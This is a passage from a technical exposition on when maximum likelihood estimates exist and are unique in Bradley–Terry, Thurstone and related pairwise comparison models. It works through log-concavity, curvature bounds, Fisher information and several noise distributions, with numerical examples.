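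*The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) extends the criterion to a large family of models that includes rankings and ordered survey answers. For pairwise comparisons, the extended criterion is whether some change in the utilities would increase the winner's lead over the loser in at least one comparison and shrink it in none. If no such change exists, an MLE exists whenever F is continuous, even for heavy-tailed choice functions such as the Cauchy. If such a change exists and F is strictly increasing everywhere, there is no MLE.

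The second half of the criterion can fail when the noise is bounded. Suppose F rises linearly from 0 at a gap of −1 to 1 at a gap of 1, and is constant outside that range. If A wins all ten comparisons with B, every gap of 1 or more gives this result probability 1, so infinitely many finite gaps fit perfectly.

A missing MLE is easy to mistake for a software problem because the usual symptoms are enormous estimates and a Hessian that the program cannot invert. Sablica and colleagues saw both when modelling 300 answers to an Austrian survey about sharing health data. They traced the failure to four respondents. All four had rated their knowledge of health data at the highest level and their trust in the insurer at one of the two lowest, and all had chosen the lowest level of willingness. No other algorithm could have produced a finite estimate. The check is simpler for win–loss data. *The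 existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes how to test for paths between all pairs of teams in time proportional to the cube of the number of teams.

In the running example under Bradley–Terry, the probability that no MLE exists is about 20% with five comparisons of each pair, 2.4% with ten and 0.03% with twenty. In almost all of these cases, A never loses or C never wins. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) notes that the MLE is less likely to exist when the utilities are widely spread or the comparisons are sparse.

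An analyst can check Ford's condition only after collecting the data, but may want some assurance beforehand. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a simple guarantee. If judges compare every pair at least m times, and κ is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest, an MLE exists with probability at least

1 − d(d − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))^m.

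For the three items, κ is e² ≈ 7.39, and the guarantee is 53% with twenty comparisons per pair and 96% with forty. It is far more pessimistic than the exact figures because it counts a sample as safe only if each item in every pair has beaten the other at least once. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives a condition for comparison graphs of any shape. The condition depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Fisher information, the matrix of expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the true utilities.

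### When the best fit is unique

Log-concavity matters most for uniqueness. Let g be the second derivative of −log F. If one changes the utilities in a direction v, the curvature of the loss is

vᵀHv = (1/(nσ²)) Σ_i g(y_i t_i) (v_(a_i) − v_(b_i))².

Suppose F is strictly log-concave, here meaning that g is positive everywhere. The sum can then be zero only if v changes the utilities of both items in every compared pair by the same amount. In a connected graph, v must then change all utilities by the same amount, and the sum-to-zero constraint leaves only v = 0. The loss therefore curves upward in every permitted direction, so it has at most one minimum. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for a strictly log-concave F, if an MLE exists, it is unique up to an additive constant if and only if the comparison graph is connected.

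Uniqueness therefore does not require strong log-concavity, whose constant γ determines how sharply the loss curves. Neither strict nor strong log-concavity guarantees that a minimum exists on an unbounded range. When A beats B ten times out of ten, the loss log(1 + e^(−t)) is strictly convex but has no minimum, because it keeps decreasing as t grows.

Without log-concavity, comparison data can yield contradictory estimates even when the win graph is strongly connected. Suppose A beats B ten times, B beats C once and C beats A once. Bradley–Terry has a single best fit, with A at 1.24, C at 0 and B at −1.24. This symmetry is expected because C has one win and one loss, and reversing every result and then swapping A and B gives the same record.

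With the Cauchy choice function and σ = 1, there are two best fits. One puts C at the top, 1.1 above A, with A 4.2 above B. The other puts C at the bottom, 1.1 below B, with A again 4.2 above B. Both give the record exactly the same probability, which is higher than under any solution with C in the middle. This is because heavy tails make one very large upset more plausible than two moderate ones. Either C's win over A or B's win over C is therefore a fluke under the model, but the data can't determine which.

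Uniqueness also helps with computation. Zermelo's method for Bradley–Terry starts from arbitrary strengths and repeatedly replaces each one with

π_i = W_i / Σ_j [N_ij/(π_i + π_j)],

where W_i is the number of wins of item i, N_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, and the right-hand side uses the old strengths. Hunter shows that the likelihood never falls from one step to the next and that, under Ford's condition, the method reaches the unique MLE from any starting point.

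Noothigattu and colleagues show that if an item has only one opponent and each has beaten the other at least once, the MLE sets the gap between them so that the model's win probability equals the observed win rate. For example, if a new item D wins three of four comparisons with C and is compared with nothing else, Bradley–Terry puts D log 3 ≈ 1.10 above C. D's estimated position relative to A and B then depends only on these four comparisons and on where C is placed relative to A and B.

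*Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (2012) extended Ford's condition from the Bradley–Terry model to rankings with log-concave noise. Gyarmati, Orbán-Mihálykó and Mihálykó (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of the Existence and Uniqueness Conditions of Parameter Estimation*, extended it to two-option comparisons with any strictly log-concave distribution.

Judges may also have more than two possible answers, such as "worse", "equal" and "better". Orbán-Mihálykó, Mihálykó and Koltay (2019), in *Incomplete paired comparisons in case of multiple choice*, model each answer as an interval into which the judge's noisy impression of the utility difference falls. The probability of an answer is then F(x) − F(y), where x and y are the interval's upper and lower ends minus the utility difference. They prove that log(F(x) − F(y)) is strictly concave in x and y together whenever the noise has a strictly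 log-concave density. They use this to derive a sufficient but not necessary condition for a unique MLE, which applies even if judges have skipped some pairs. Gyarmati, Mihálykó and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models*, later found a necessary and sufficient condition for three options, where the analyst must also estimate the largest difference that judges treat as a tie.

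### Why the utilities need a bound

The range bound B guarantees that an MLE exists, because a continuous loss has a minimum on a closed and bounded set. If B = 1 and one item beats another ten times out of ten, their estimated utilities are 1 and −1. The estimates would be the same after a thousand wins out of a thousand, so the size of the estimated gap comes from the assumed bound, and the data show only that the gap is large.

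The bound is also needed because without it, every estimator has an infinite worst-case error, no matter how many comparisons it uses. Shah and colleagues prove this by considering the record in which the item with the higher utility wins all n comparisons. Each win has a probability of at least 1/2, so the record has a probability of at least 2^(−n). Multiplying all the utilities by any positive constant c keeps the items in the same order, so the record's probability is still at least 2^(−n).

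An estimator that receives this record has to return some answer, ŵ, and it cannot adapt the answer to c, which it does not know. If the true utilities are cw, the expected squared error is therefore at least

2^(−n) ‖ŵ − cw‖².

For a fixed n, this grows without limit as c increases. Suppose an estimator returns a gap of 5 whenever A wins all ten comparisons with B. If the true gap is 1,000, the squared error is about 990,000. Multiplying by 2^(−10), or roughly 0.001, gives an expected squared error of at least about 967.

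Larger multiples of w fit the record better, but the proof needs only that the same record can occur under every multiple, with probability at least 2^(−n). The proof covers all estimators, including those that avoid infinite estimates by penalising large utilities.

The difficulty affects estimates of the size of the utilities much more than it affects predictions. Under Bradley–Terry, a utility gap of 8 and a gap of 80 both mean that the better item wins more than 99.9% of the time, so mistaking one gap for the other barely changes forecasts of choices between these two items.

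The bound also makes the model's predictions depend on σ. Shah and colleagues did not know the noise scale in their Mechanical Turk experiments. They rescaled the true quantities so that the largest had size 1, set B = 1, and chose σ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicted answers left out of the fit. Without a bound, every σ would have predicted equally well, because the estimated utilities would have grown or shrunk in proportion. With B fixed, a larger σ limits how uneven the predicted choice probabilities can be.

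Setting B too low causes an error that more data cannot correct. If the true gap between two items is 4, but B = 1 and σ = 1, the estimated gap cannot exceed 2. A large enough B avoids this error, but it also permits gaps where −log F is nearly linear, which reduces γ.

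## How strong log-concavity bounds the curvature of the likelihood

With a noise scale of 1, raising the range bound B from 1 to 5 cuts γ from 0.105 to 0.000045 in the Bradley–Terry model and from 0.114 to less than 10^(−21) in the Thurstone model.

### Log-concave, strictly and strongly log-concave

A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph, and convex if the line never falls below it. A positive function f is log-concave if log f is concave, or equivalently if −log f is convex. When −log f has a second derivative, the grades of log-concavity used here are conditions on that derivative:

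- f is log-concave if the second derivative is at least 0 at every point.
- f is strictly log-concave if it is greater than 0 at every point.
- f is strongly log-concave if it is at least γ at every point, for a single γ above 0.

Strong log-concavity keeps the curvature of −log f at or above a positive constant γ, whereas strict log-concavity lets it approach zero. Saumard and Wellner (2014), in *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity*, give an equivalent form of the strong condition, in which −log f − γt²/2 must be convex. So halfway between two points a distance r apart, −log f lies at least γr²/8 below the straight line joining its values at those points. In the Bradley–Terry model, −log Λ is 2.127 at a gap of −2 and 0.127 at a gap of 2, so the line passes through 1.127 at a gap of 0. The function's value there is 0.693, which is 0.434 below the line. With γ = 0.105, the condition requires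 a difference of at least 0.21.

For pairwise comparisons, Shah and colleagues require the choice function F to be strongly log-concave only for gaps between −2B/σ and 2B/σ. Much of the statistical literature applies the term "strongly log-concave" to a probability density, usually on the whole line. The normal density is strongly log-concave everywhere, since the second derivative of −log φ is exactly 1, but its distribution function Φ, which is the Thurstone choice function, is strongly log-concave only on ranges with an upper limit. Saumard and Wellner list the logistic density as strictly but not strongly log-concave on the whole line. This is consistent with Shah and colleagues calling the Bradley–Terry model strongly log-concave, because they are describing its choice function Λ on a bounded range.

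### Why the condition needs a range

No choice function can be strongly log-concave on the whole line. Let h = −log F. Since F is a probability that increases with the gap, h is never negative and never increases. The symmetry of F gives F(0) = 1/2, so h equals log 2 at gap 0 and can fall by at most log 2 as the gap grows.

Suppose the second derivative of h is at least γ everywhere between 0 and some gap T. The slope of h at T is at most zero. At an earlier gap s, the slope must be lower by at least γ(T − s), so

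h′(s) ≤ −γ(T − s).

Adding up these slopes from 0 to T shows that h falls by at least γT²/2. It has only log 2 to fall, and therefore

γ ≤ 2 log 2 / T² ≈ 1.386/T².

No positive γ satisfies this condition for every T. With T = 2B/σ, γ can be at most about 0.347(σ/B)² for any choice function, so doubling B reduces this ceiling to a quarter of its value. The two standard models have values of γ below the ceiling. At T = 10, the ceiling is 0.014, about 300 times the Bradley–Terry value.

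### The curvature of the two standard models

From here on, let t be the winner's utility minus the loser's, divided by σ. Then t is positive when the item with the higher utility won and negative when it lost.

Under Bradley–Terry, the penalty for an outcome is log(1 + e^(−t)). Its first derivative is −(1 − Λ(t)), and its second is

Λ(t)(1 − Λ(t)).

Under Thurstone, the penalty is −log Φ(t), with first derivative −λ(t), where λ = φ/Φ is the normal density divided by the normal distribution function. Since φ′(t) = −tφ(t), differentiating again gives

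λ(t)(t + λ(t)).

| Winner's utility minus loser's (t) | Curvature, Bradley–Terry | Curvature, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.953 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.886 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 8 × 10^(−22) |

The constant γ is the smallest curvature on the permitted range. For Bradley–Terry the minimum lies at both ends of the range, as *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons* (2022) and *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) prove, and its γ is κ/(1 + κ)², where κ is the largest permitted ratio between two strengths. For Thurstone the minimum lies only at the upper end, where the better item wins and the gap between the items is the largest permitted.

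The Bradley–Terry column is the same above and below zero, so a comparison contributes the same curvature whoever wins. In the Thurstone model, an upset contributes far more than an expected result. *Approximating Mills ratio* (2013) proves a convexity property of the normal distribution, which implies that this curvature keeps rising as the upset gets larger. Pinelis (2015), in *Exact bounds on the inverse Mills ratio and its derivatives*, proves a limit which implies that the curvature approaches 1 as the upset grows.

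If the judge reported the perceived difference as a number, with normal noise of standard deviation 1, the curvature would be 1. A choice shows only the sign of that difference. With this noise, the curvature of an outcome equals 1 minus the variance that remains in the noise once the winner is known.

When the worse item wins despite a utility gap of 2, the noise must have exceeded 2, and normal noise that exceeds 2 rarely does so by much (0.37 on average). Its remaining standard deviation is only 0.34, so the analyst knows the perceived difference almost as well as if the judge had reported it. When the better item wins at the same gap, the analyst learns little, because the noise could have been anything above −2 and its standard deviation falls only from 1 to 0.94.

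Logistic noise has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. If it exceeds 2, it does so by 1.06 on average, and if it exceeds 4, by 1.01. A large upset therefore leaves the perceived difference about as uncertain as a moderate one. When the gap is already large, each further unit divides the probability of an upset by roughly 2.7, so the penalty becomes almost linear in the gap. In the Thurstone model, which uses Gaussian noise, this factor grows with the gap, from 17 between gaps of 2 and 3 to 110 between gaps of 4 and 5.

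### Equal gaps and equal win probabilities

A gap of 4 means that the better item wins 98.2% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 99.997% of the time under Thurstone. When the better item wins, Bradley–Terry has 33 times the curvature of Thurstone at this gap, but the comparison is misleading because the same gap stands for different degrees of dominance in the two models.

One can instead compare the models at equal win probabilities. This also requires matching their units of utility, so the next table uses σ = 1.7 for Thurstone, the value that earlier brought the two models' probabilities close together. The table gives curvature per squared unit of utility.

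| Better item's win probability | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone, better item wins | Thurstone, upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.31 |

On this basis, Thurstone has the higher curvature for lopsided pairs, by a factor of about two at 99%. Its γ collapses for large B mostly because such a B allows extreme win probabilities. An analyst who sets B by assuming that no item wins more than 99% of its comparisons with another gets a usable γ from either model, but setting B = 5 with σ = 1 because it seems safely large makes the Thurstone γ practically zero.

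### From one comparison to the Hessian

The curvature discussed so far is that of a single penalty as its gap changes. The next few steps use it to bound the Hessian H of the average negative log-likelihood ℓ. As before, g is the second derivative of −log F, and t_i is the gap between items a_i and b_i in comparison i, regardless of which item won.

If a_i wins, the penalty is −log F(t_i), and its second derivative with respect to the gap is g(t_i). The range bound keeps t_i between −2B/σ and 2B/σ, so g(t_i) ≥ γ.

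If b_i wins, the penalty is −log(1 − F(t_i)). The condition on F doesn't directly cover 1 − F, so the proof needs the symmetry 1 − F(t) = F(−t). This makes the penalty −log F(−t_i), whose second derivative is g(−t_i). The permitted range is symmetric around zero, so it also contains −t_i, and therefore g(−t_i) ≥ γ.

Without symmetry, this step can fail even for an increasing F. An example is F(t) = (t + 1)/(t + 2) for gaps between −0.5 and 0.5. It equals 1/2 at gap 0 and is strongly log-concave on that range, with γ = 0.28. But 1 − F(t) = 1/(t + 2), so −log(1 − F(t)) curves downward. At gap 0, each win for a_i adds 0.75 to the curvature of the loss and each win for b_i subtracts 0.25, so the loss curves downward there if b_i wins more than three quarters of the comparisons.

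Moving the utilities in a direction v changes the gap t_i at the rate (v_(a_i) − v_(b_i))/σ, so each second derivative enters the earlier formula for vᵀHv multiplied by the square of that rate. Replacing every second derivative by its lower bound γ gives

vᵀHv ≥ (γ/σ²) · (1/n) Σ_i (v_(a_i) − v_(b_i))².

The average on the right is vᵀLv, where L is the Laplacian of the comparison graph. Its diagonal entries are the shares of comparisons that involve each item, and its off-diagonal entries are minus the shares of each pair. Since the inequality holds for every v, one can write it as

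H ⪰ (γ/σ²) L,

meaning that H has at least as much curvature as (γ/σ²)L in every direction. The choice function enters the right-hand side only through γ, and the choice of which pairs to compare enters only through L. The inequality holds at every permitted w and for every possible record of wins and losses.

If v raises all utilities by the same amount, every term (v_(a_i) − v_(b_i))² is zero and so are both sides of the inequality, as shift-invariance requires. For directions whose entries sum to zero, vᵀLv is at least λ2(L) times the squared length of v. The curvature in any such direction of length 1 is therefore at least

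γ λ2(L)/σ².

If the comparison graph is in several separate pieces, λ2(L) is zero and this last bound gives no information. This happens routinely in preferential Bayesian optimization, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine in *Adaptive KappaSharp*. In this method, an algorithm searches for the best design, such as the settings of a controller, by asking a person to compare two designs at a time. The standard rule for choosing questions nearly always picks two new designs, so nearly every question adds a separate piece to the graph. Shao and colleagues prove that the rank of the Thurstone Hessian, which is the number of independent directions with any curvature, equals the number of items minus the number of pieces. Fifty questions about 100 different designs therefore give curvature in only 50 directions. In the other 50, the estimates depend entirely on prior assumptions about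 how utility varies with the design. Shao and colleagues add a penalty that stabilises the fit, but note that it provides no real information from comparisons.

The curvature bound also limits how slowly the loss can rise. For any two permitted utility vectors w and w + Δ,

ℓ(w + Δ) ≥ ℓ(w) + ∇ℓ(w)ᵀΔ + (γ/(2σ²)) ΔᵀLΔ,

where ∇ℓ(w) is the vector of first derivatives. Shah and colleagues leave out the factor 1/2 at this step, and Makur and Singh include it in their version of the proof. The omission affects only constant factors in the results that follow from it.

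The curvature also has an upper bound. A Bradley–Terry comparison never contributes more than 1/4, a fact used in *Accelerated MM Algorithms*, so H has at most the curvature of L/(4σ²). The ratio of the upper bound to the lower, 1/(4γ), affects how fast gradient descent finds the minimum. With σ = 1, the ratio is 2.4 for B = 1, 14 for B = 2 and about 5,500 for B = 5. A large B can therefore slow the computation as well as weaken the guarantee.

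### The three items

In the running example, B = 1 and σ = 1, so the Bradley–Terry γ is 0.105. Suppose first that judges compare only neighbours, A with B and B with C, equally often. The Laplacian is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

with eigenvalues 0, 0.5 and 1.5. Hence λ2(L) = 0.5, and the curvature is at least 0.105 × 0.5 ≈ 0.052 in every direction of length 1 that keeps the sum of the utilities fixed. The weakest direction raises A and lowers C by the same amount, because no judge compares those two directly.

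If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the eigenvalues of L are 0, 1 and 1, and the bound doubles to 0.105. No other division of the comparisons gives a larger bound, because the eigenvalues always add up to 2 and so the smaller of the two nonzero ones cannot exceed 1.

The curvature at the true utilities is higher than the bound in both designs. Its smallest value is 0.098 when judges compare only neighbours and 0.136 when they compare all pairs. The bound is lower because it allows for a gap of 2 in every compared pair, whereas neighbours differ by only 1. It also overstates the advantage of comparing all pairs, giving a factor of 2. The factor at the true utilities is 1.4, because the extra pair, A and C, is the most lopsided. An analyst who knew beforehand that neighbours differ by at most 1 could use γ = 0.197 for those comparisons, which would raise the bound for the neighbours-only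 design to the exact value of 0.098.

More noise shrinks the gaps, which raises γ, but it also raises σ², and the bound divides γ by σ². With B = 1 and all pairs compared equally often, the bound is 0.005 at σ = 0.25, peaks at 0.110 near σ = 0.83 and falls to 0.015 at σ = 4. With very little noise, the better item of a widely separated pair almost always wins, so we can learn the order of the items from the results but hardly the distance between them, while with a lot of noise every comparison is close to a coin toss.

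### Fisher information

Strong log-concavity restricts the curvature of each possible outcome separately. Statisticians more often work with the Fisher information, which averages the curvature over the outcomes using the model's own probabilities. For a pair with gap t, a wins with probability F(t) and contributes g(t), and b wins with probability 1 − F(t) and contributes g(−t). Writing out both second derivatives gives

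- F · g(t) = F′²/F − F″
- (1 − F) · g(−t) = F′²/(1 − F) + F″

where F and its derivatives are all taken at t. The terms with F″ cancel in the sum, leaving

I(t) = F′(t)² / (F(t)(1 − F(t))).

The same expression is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap. That slope is F′/F if a wins and −F′/(1 − F) if b wins, and it averages to zero under the model. Shah and colleagues need both the variance and the curvature, because the slopes are the source of random error in the estimate and the curvature limits how far that error can move it.

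Under Bradley–Terry, F′ = F(1 − F), so the Fisher information is Λ(1 − Λ), which equals the curvature for either outcome. The Hessian computed earlier for the three items is therefore also their Fisher information matrix, whatever the judges chose. Under Thurstone, the two differ. At a gap of 2, the curvature is 0.114 if the better item wins and 0.886 if it loses, and the Fisher information is 0.131. Upsets occur in 2.3% of comparisons at that gap but account for 15% of the information.

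If both outcomes have a curvature of at least γ, so does their average, which is the Fisher information. The converse fails, because the Fisher information is positive wherever F has a positive slope, even if one outcome has negative curvature. For example, under the heavy-tailed Cauchy choice function, at a gap of 2, a win for the better item has a curvature of 0.065 and an upset has a curvature of −0.159. Upsets have a probability of about 15%, so the average is still positive, at 0.032. But a record with many upsets can make the loss curve downward, which is why the Cauchy model had two best fits for the same data.

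Requiring a minimum curvature for every outcome makes the loss convex over the whole permitted range in every sample, however small or unusual. Positive Fisher information at the true utilities means only that the average curvature is positive at that point. In large samples the actual curvature there will be close to the average, but the loss could still have a second minimum elsewhere.

The averaging also assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. If Thurstone's model puts a pair's gap at 2 but upsets actually happen 10% of the time, the average curvature at that gap is 0.191 instead of 0.131. A bound that holds for each outcome doesn't depend on how often the outcomes occur. Makur and Singh can therefore use it when testing whether a model fits, where they cannot assume that the model is true. However, fewer choices of F satisfy such a bound, and the Cauchy function does not satisfy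 it on the running example's range.

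## Which noise distributions satisfy the assumptions

Shift-invariance allows almost any noise that does not depend on the utilities. Strong log-concavity is much more restrictive. Normal noise satisfies it on every bounded range, but the condition fails on the range of the running example when a judge answers one question in ten at random. Below, the noise scale is 1 except where it differs between judges.

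### From noise on each item to a choice function

When a judge's impressions of items a and b contain noise, F is the distribution function of the noise difference, ε_b − ε_a. If the two noise terms are independent draws from one distribution with density f, the density of that difference at t is

p(t) = ∫ f(y + t) f(y) dy,

which adds up all the ways in which two draws can differ by t.

If each item's noise is normal with a variance of 1/2, the difference between two items' noise terms is normal with a variance of 1, so F = Φ, which is the Thurstone model.

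For Gumbel noise, it helps to think of waiting times. A Gumbel draw is −log Y, where Y is an exponentially distributed waiting time with an average of 1. Item a then wins when w_a − log Y_a exceeds w_b − log Y_b, which is the same as

Y_a / e^(w_a) < Y_b / e^(w_b).

If independent standard Gumbel noise G_i is added to each item's utility w_i, then e^(−(w_i + G_i)) is distributed like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate e^(w_i). The item with the highest noisy utility has the shortest waiting time. Each event comes first with probability proportional to its rate, so a beats b with probability e^(w_a)/(e^(w_a) + e^(w_b)) = Λ(w_a − w_b), where Λ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model. With more than two items, the same argument gives Plackett–Luce. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*,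 credits the result to Holman and Marley.

*Parameter Estimation for Generalized Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2016) lists two more standard kinds of item noise, Laplace and uniform. If the noise on each item is uniform on an interval of width 3, the difference between two items' noise has a triangular density between −3 and 3. F is then strongly log-concave on the running example's range, with γ = 0.131, slightly more than the 0.105 of Bradley–Terry. The drawback is that an upset has probability zero when the better item leads by 3 or more.

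Some choice functions do not come from two independent draws of the same noise at all. For any number k, the average of cos(k(ε_b − ε_a)) over such draws equals

(average of cos kε)² + (average of sin kε)²,

which cannot be negative. Now suppose the noise difference were uniform between −1 and 1. The average of cos(4.5t) over that interval is sin(4.5)/4.5 = −0.217, so no item noise can produce it. (In the language of probability theory, the characteristic function of the uniform distribution takes negative values.) The choice function itself, F(t) = (1 + t)/2, is still strongly log-concave for gaps between −1 and 1, with γ = 1/4. Since the curvature bound uses only F, it applies here even though no story about independent item noise lies behind F.

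### Prékopa's theorem

One can often tell that F is log-concave from the item noise alone, without computing F, because integrating a log-concave function of several variables over some of them leaves a log-concave function of the rest. Prékopa showed this in *On logarithmic concave measures and functions* (1973). The result came out of stochastic programming, the study of decisions under uncertain constraints. In *Logarithmic concave measures with application to stochastic programming* (1971), Prékopa had considered problems in which constraints must hold with a prescribed probability, and needed that probability to be a well-behaved function of the decision.

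In comparisons, if the item noise has a log-concave density, then so does the noise difference, and F is therefore log-concave.

If f is log-concave, then so is p, where p(t) is the area under the curve f(y + t) f(y) as y varies and the gap t stays fixed. The product f(y + t) f(y) is log-concave in y and t together, because its logarithm is a sum of two concave functions. At the midpoint of any (t₁, y₁) and (t₂, y₂), the product is therefore at least the geometric mean of its values at those two points. Prékopa's integral inequality extends this to the areas, so the value of p at the gap halfway between t₁ and t₂ is at least the geometric mean of p(t₁) and p(t₂), which makes p log-concave. Prékopa notes that Ibragimov had already proved this one-dimensional case in 1956.

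The second step, from p to F, has a short direct proof when p is smooth. Log-concavity of p means that p′/p never increases, so for every s below t,

p′(s) ≥ p(s) · p′(t)/p(t).

Adding this up over all s from −∞ to t gives p(t) ≥ F(t) p′(t)/p(t), or

p(t)² − F(t) p′(t) ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the second derivative of −log F multiplied by F², so F is log-concave.

By the same calculation, the curvature is zero at t only if p′/p is constant from −∞ to t, which makes the lower tail of p exactly exponential. For any other smooth, positive, log-concave p, the curvature is positive everywhere, and its minimum γ on any bounded range is positive.

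With normal or Gumbel noise, the difference between two independent noise terms cannot have an exactly exponential tail, because such a tail is log-concave but not strictly so. Both noise densities are strictly log-concave, and Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, proved that the sum of two independent terms with strictly log-concave densities also has a strictly log-concave density. This covers the difference, which is the sum of one term and the negative of the other. Zhao and Xia found no earlier proof, although the corresponding results for ordinary and strong log-concavity were well known.

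If p is highest at zero and falls on both sides, p′ is negative or zero at positive gaps, so p² − F p′ is positive wherever p is positive. Log-concavity can then fail only at negative gaps, which occur when the worse item wins.

### Laplace noise

The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed a model of choice in 1969 that leads to an exactly exponential tail. Each option has a threshold, which is lower for more preferred options, and the animal draws a random level of excitation on each trial. If the level reaches neither threshold, the animal draws again. If it reaches only the lower one, the animal takes the preferred option, and if it reaches both, the animal picks at random.

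Let S_a and S_b be the probabilities that the excitation reaches the thresholds of a and b, with a preferred. Once the excitation has reached a's threshold, it has also reached b's with probability S_b/S_a, and b then wins half the time. Defining utility as w = log S gives b a probability of

½ e^(−(w_a − w_b)).

This is the choice function for a noise difference with a Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with exponential tails:

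- F(t) = e^t/2 for t below 0
- F(t) = 1 − e^(−t)/2 for t of 0 or more

Yellott shows that exponential noise on each item makes F a Laplace distribution function, which is not strongly log-concave. Exponential noise is log-concave, so log-concave item noise does not guarantee a strongly log-concave F.

In Dawkins' model, −log F(t) is the straight line log 2 − t for negative gaps, so an upset adds no curvature, and γ is zero on any range that includes negative gaps. Makur and Singh mention the model as a generalized Thurstone model, but their test assumes strong log-concavity, so it does not cover this case.

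The missing curvature can leave an estimate undetermined. In an earlier record, A beat B ten times, B beat C once and C beat A once. Bradley–Terry put C halfway between A and B. Under Dawkins' model, the best fit puts A above B by log 5.5 ≈ 1.70, but C can be anywhere between them. Moving C up by 0.1 lowers the penalty for C's win over A by 0.1 and raises the penalty for B's win over C by the same amount.

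More data removes the problem. Wins by the better item still add curvature, such as 0.078 at a gap of 2. If each item in a pair has won at least once, then at any nonzero gap at least one of those wins belongs to the better item. The Fisher information at a gap of t is 1/(2e^t − 1), which is positive everywhere and equals 0.073 at a gap of 2.

Laplace noise on each *item* gives a different result. The difference of two Laplace draws has the distribution function

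F(t) = (2 − t) e^t / 4 for t of 0 or less,

and the curvature is 1/(2 − t)². This is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.0625 at −2, which is also γ for the running example. The factor 2 − t bends the tail just enough to make the curvature positive. A statement that "the noise is Laplace" is therefore ambiguous until one knows whether it describes the items or the difference between them.

Laplace noise on the gap is the extreme case among log-concave choice functions. If −log F is convex, it lies above its tangent at zero, so an item that trails by t wins with probability at most

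½ e^(−2F′(0)t).

Dawkins' model reaches this limit at every gap. No log-concave choice function with the same slope at zero allows more upsets.

### Cauchy noise

The Cauchy distribution exceeds that limit. Its choice function has a slope of 1/π at zero. A log-concave choice function with the same slope gives at most 14.0% upsets at a gap of 2, while the Cauchy function gives 14.8%. The excess is larger at a gap of 8, where the limit is 0.3% and the Cauchy function gives 4.0%.

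Differentiating −log F twice shows that the curvature is positive exactly when

t F(t) > −1/(2π).

The Cauchy choice function is not log-concave at gaps below about −0.43. A gap of that size gives the better item a 63% chance of winning, so the negative log-likelihood of any upset in a more lopsided pair has negative curvature. Putting Cauchy noise on each item leads to the same problem, because the difference of two Cauchy draws is also Cauchy, with twice the width.

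Log-concavity means that a one-unit improvement multiplies an item's chance of winning by at least as large a factor when the item is further behind. Under Bradley–Terry, the factor is 1.86 for an item one unit behind and 2.72 for an item ten units behind. Under the Cauchy function, it falls from 2 to 1.11, because an item that is far behind wins mostly through an enormous fluctuation in the noise, and one more unit of utility hardly matters.

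### Judges who sometimes answer at random

Inattentive judges have the same effect without any exotic distribution. Suppose a judge follows Bradley–Terry in 90% of comparisons and tosses a coin in the other 10%. The choice function is

F(t) = 0.05 + 0.9 Λ(t).

Writing Λ for Λ(t), the curvature of −log F is positive exactly when

0.9Λ² + 0.1Λ − 0.05 > 0,

which requires Λ to be above 0.187 and the gap to be above −1.47. At a gap of 1.47, the stronger item wins 78% of the time. In the running example, an upset between A and B still has positive curvature, but a win for C over A, at a gap of −2, has a curvature of −0.097.

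At a gap of 2, about a third of upsets are coin tosses made in a moment of inattention, which carry no information about the items. This share grows with the gap, reaching about three quarters at a gap of 4. The penalty for an upset never exceeds −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0, however far apart the items are.

Because of this ceiling, two widely separated estimates can fit equally well. Suppose many comparisons have fixed A's lead over B at 3.37, so that A wins 92% of the time, and that a new item C beats A once and loses to B once. Bradley–Terry would put C halfway between them. Under the random-answer model, the total penalty for C's two results is 3.31 if C is halfway, 3.22 if C is level with A or with B, and close to 3.05 if C is far above A or far below B. The best fit therefore puts C at either the top of the permitted range, with the loss to B explained as a random answer, or the bottom, with the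 win over A explained that way.

The ceiling also affects whether an estimate exists. If A beats B in 97 of 100 comparisons, each has beaten the other, so by Ford's condition Bradley–Terry has a finite MLE. But the random-answer model never gives A more than a 95% chance of winning, so the likelihood keeps increasing as the utility gap grows, and there is no finite MLE.

The tolerable rate of inattention depends on the range of utility gaps. For gaps between −2 and 2, F stays log-concave as long as judges answer fewer than about 3.6% of questions at random. Random answers to 1% of questions lower γ from 0.105 to 0.070, and the theory still applies. For gaps between −3 and 3, even 1% is too much, because at that rate log-concavity fails below −2.65.

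### Judges with different noise scales

Log-concavity can fail even when every judge follows Bradley–Terry exactly. Suppose half the judges are careful, with σ = 0.5, and half are careless, with σ = 2. If the analyst doesn't know who made which comparison, the choice function for a utility difference u is the average

F(u) = ½ Λ(2u) + ½ Λ(u/2).

The average of the two terms is not log-concave, even though each term is. Sums of log-concave functions need not be log-concave, whereas products always are, because multiplying the functions adds their concave logarithms. In this example, the negative log-likelihood of an upset has negative curvature when the utility difference between the items is between about 0.51 and 2.92, where the better item wins 65% to 90% of the time.

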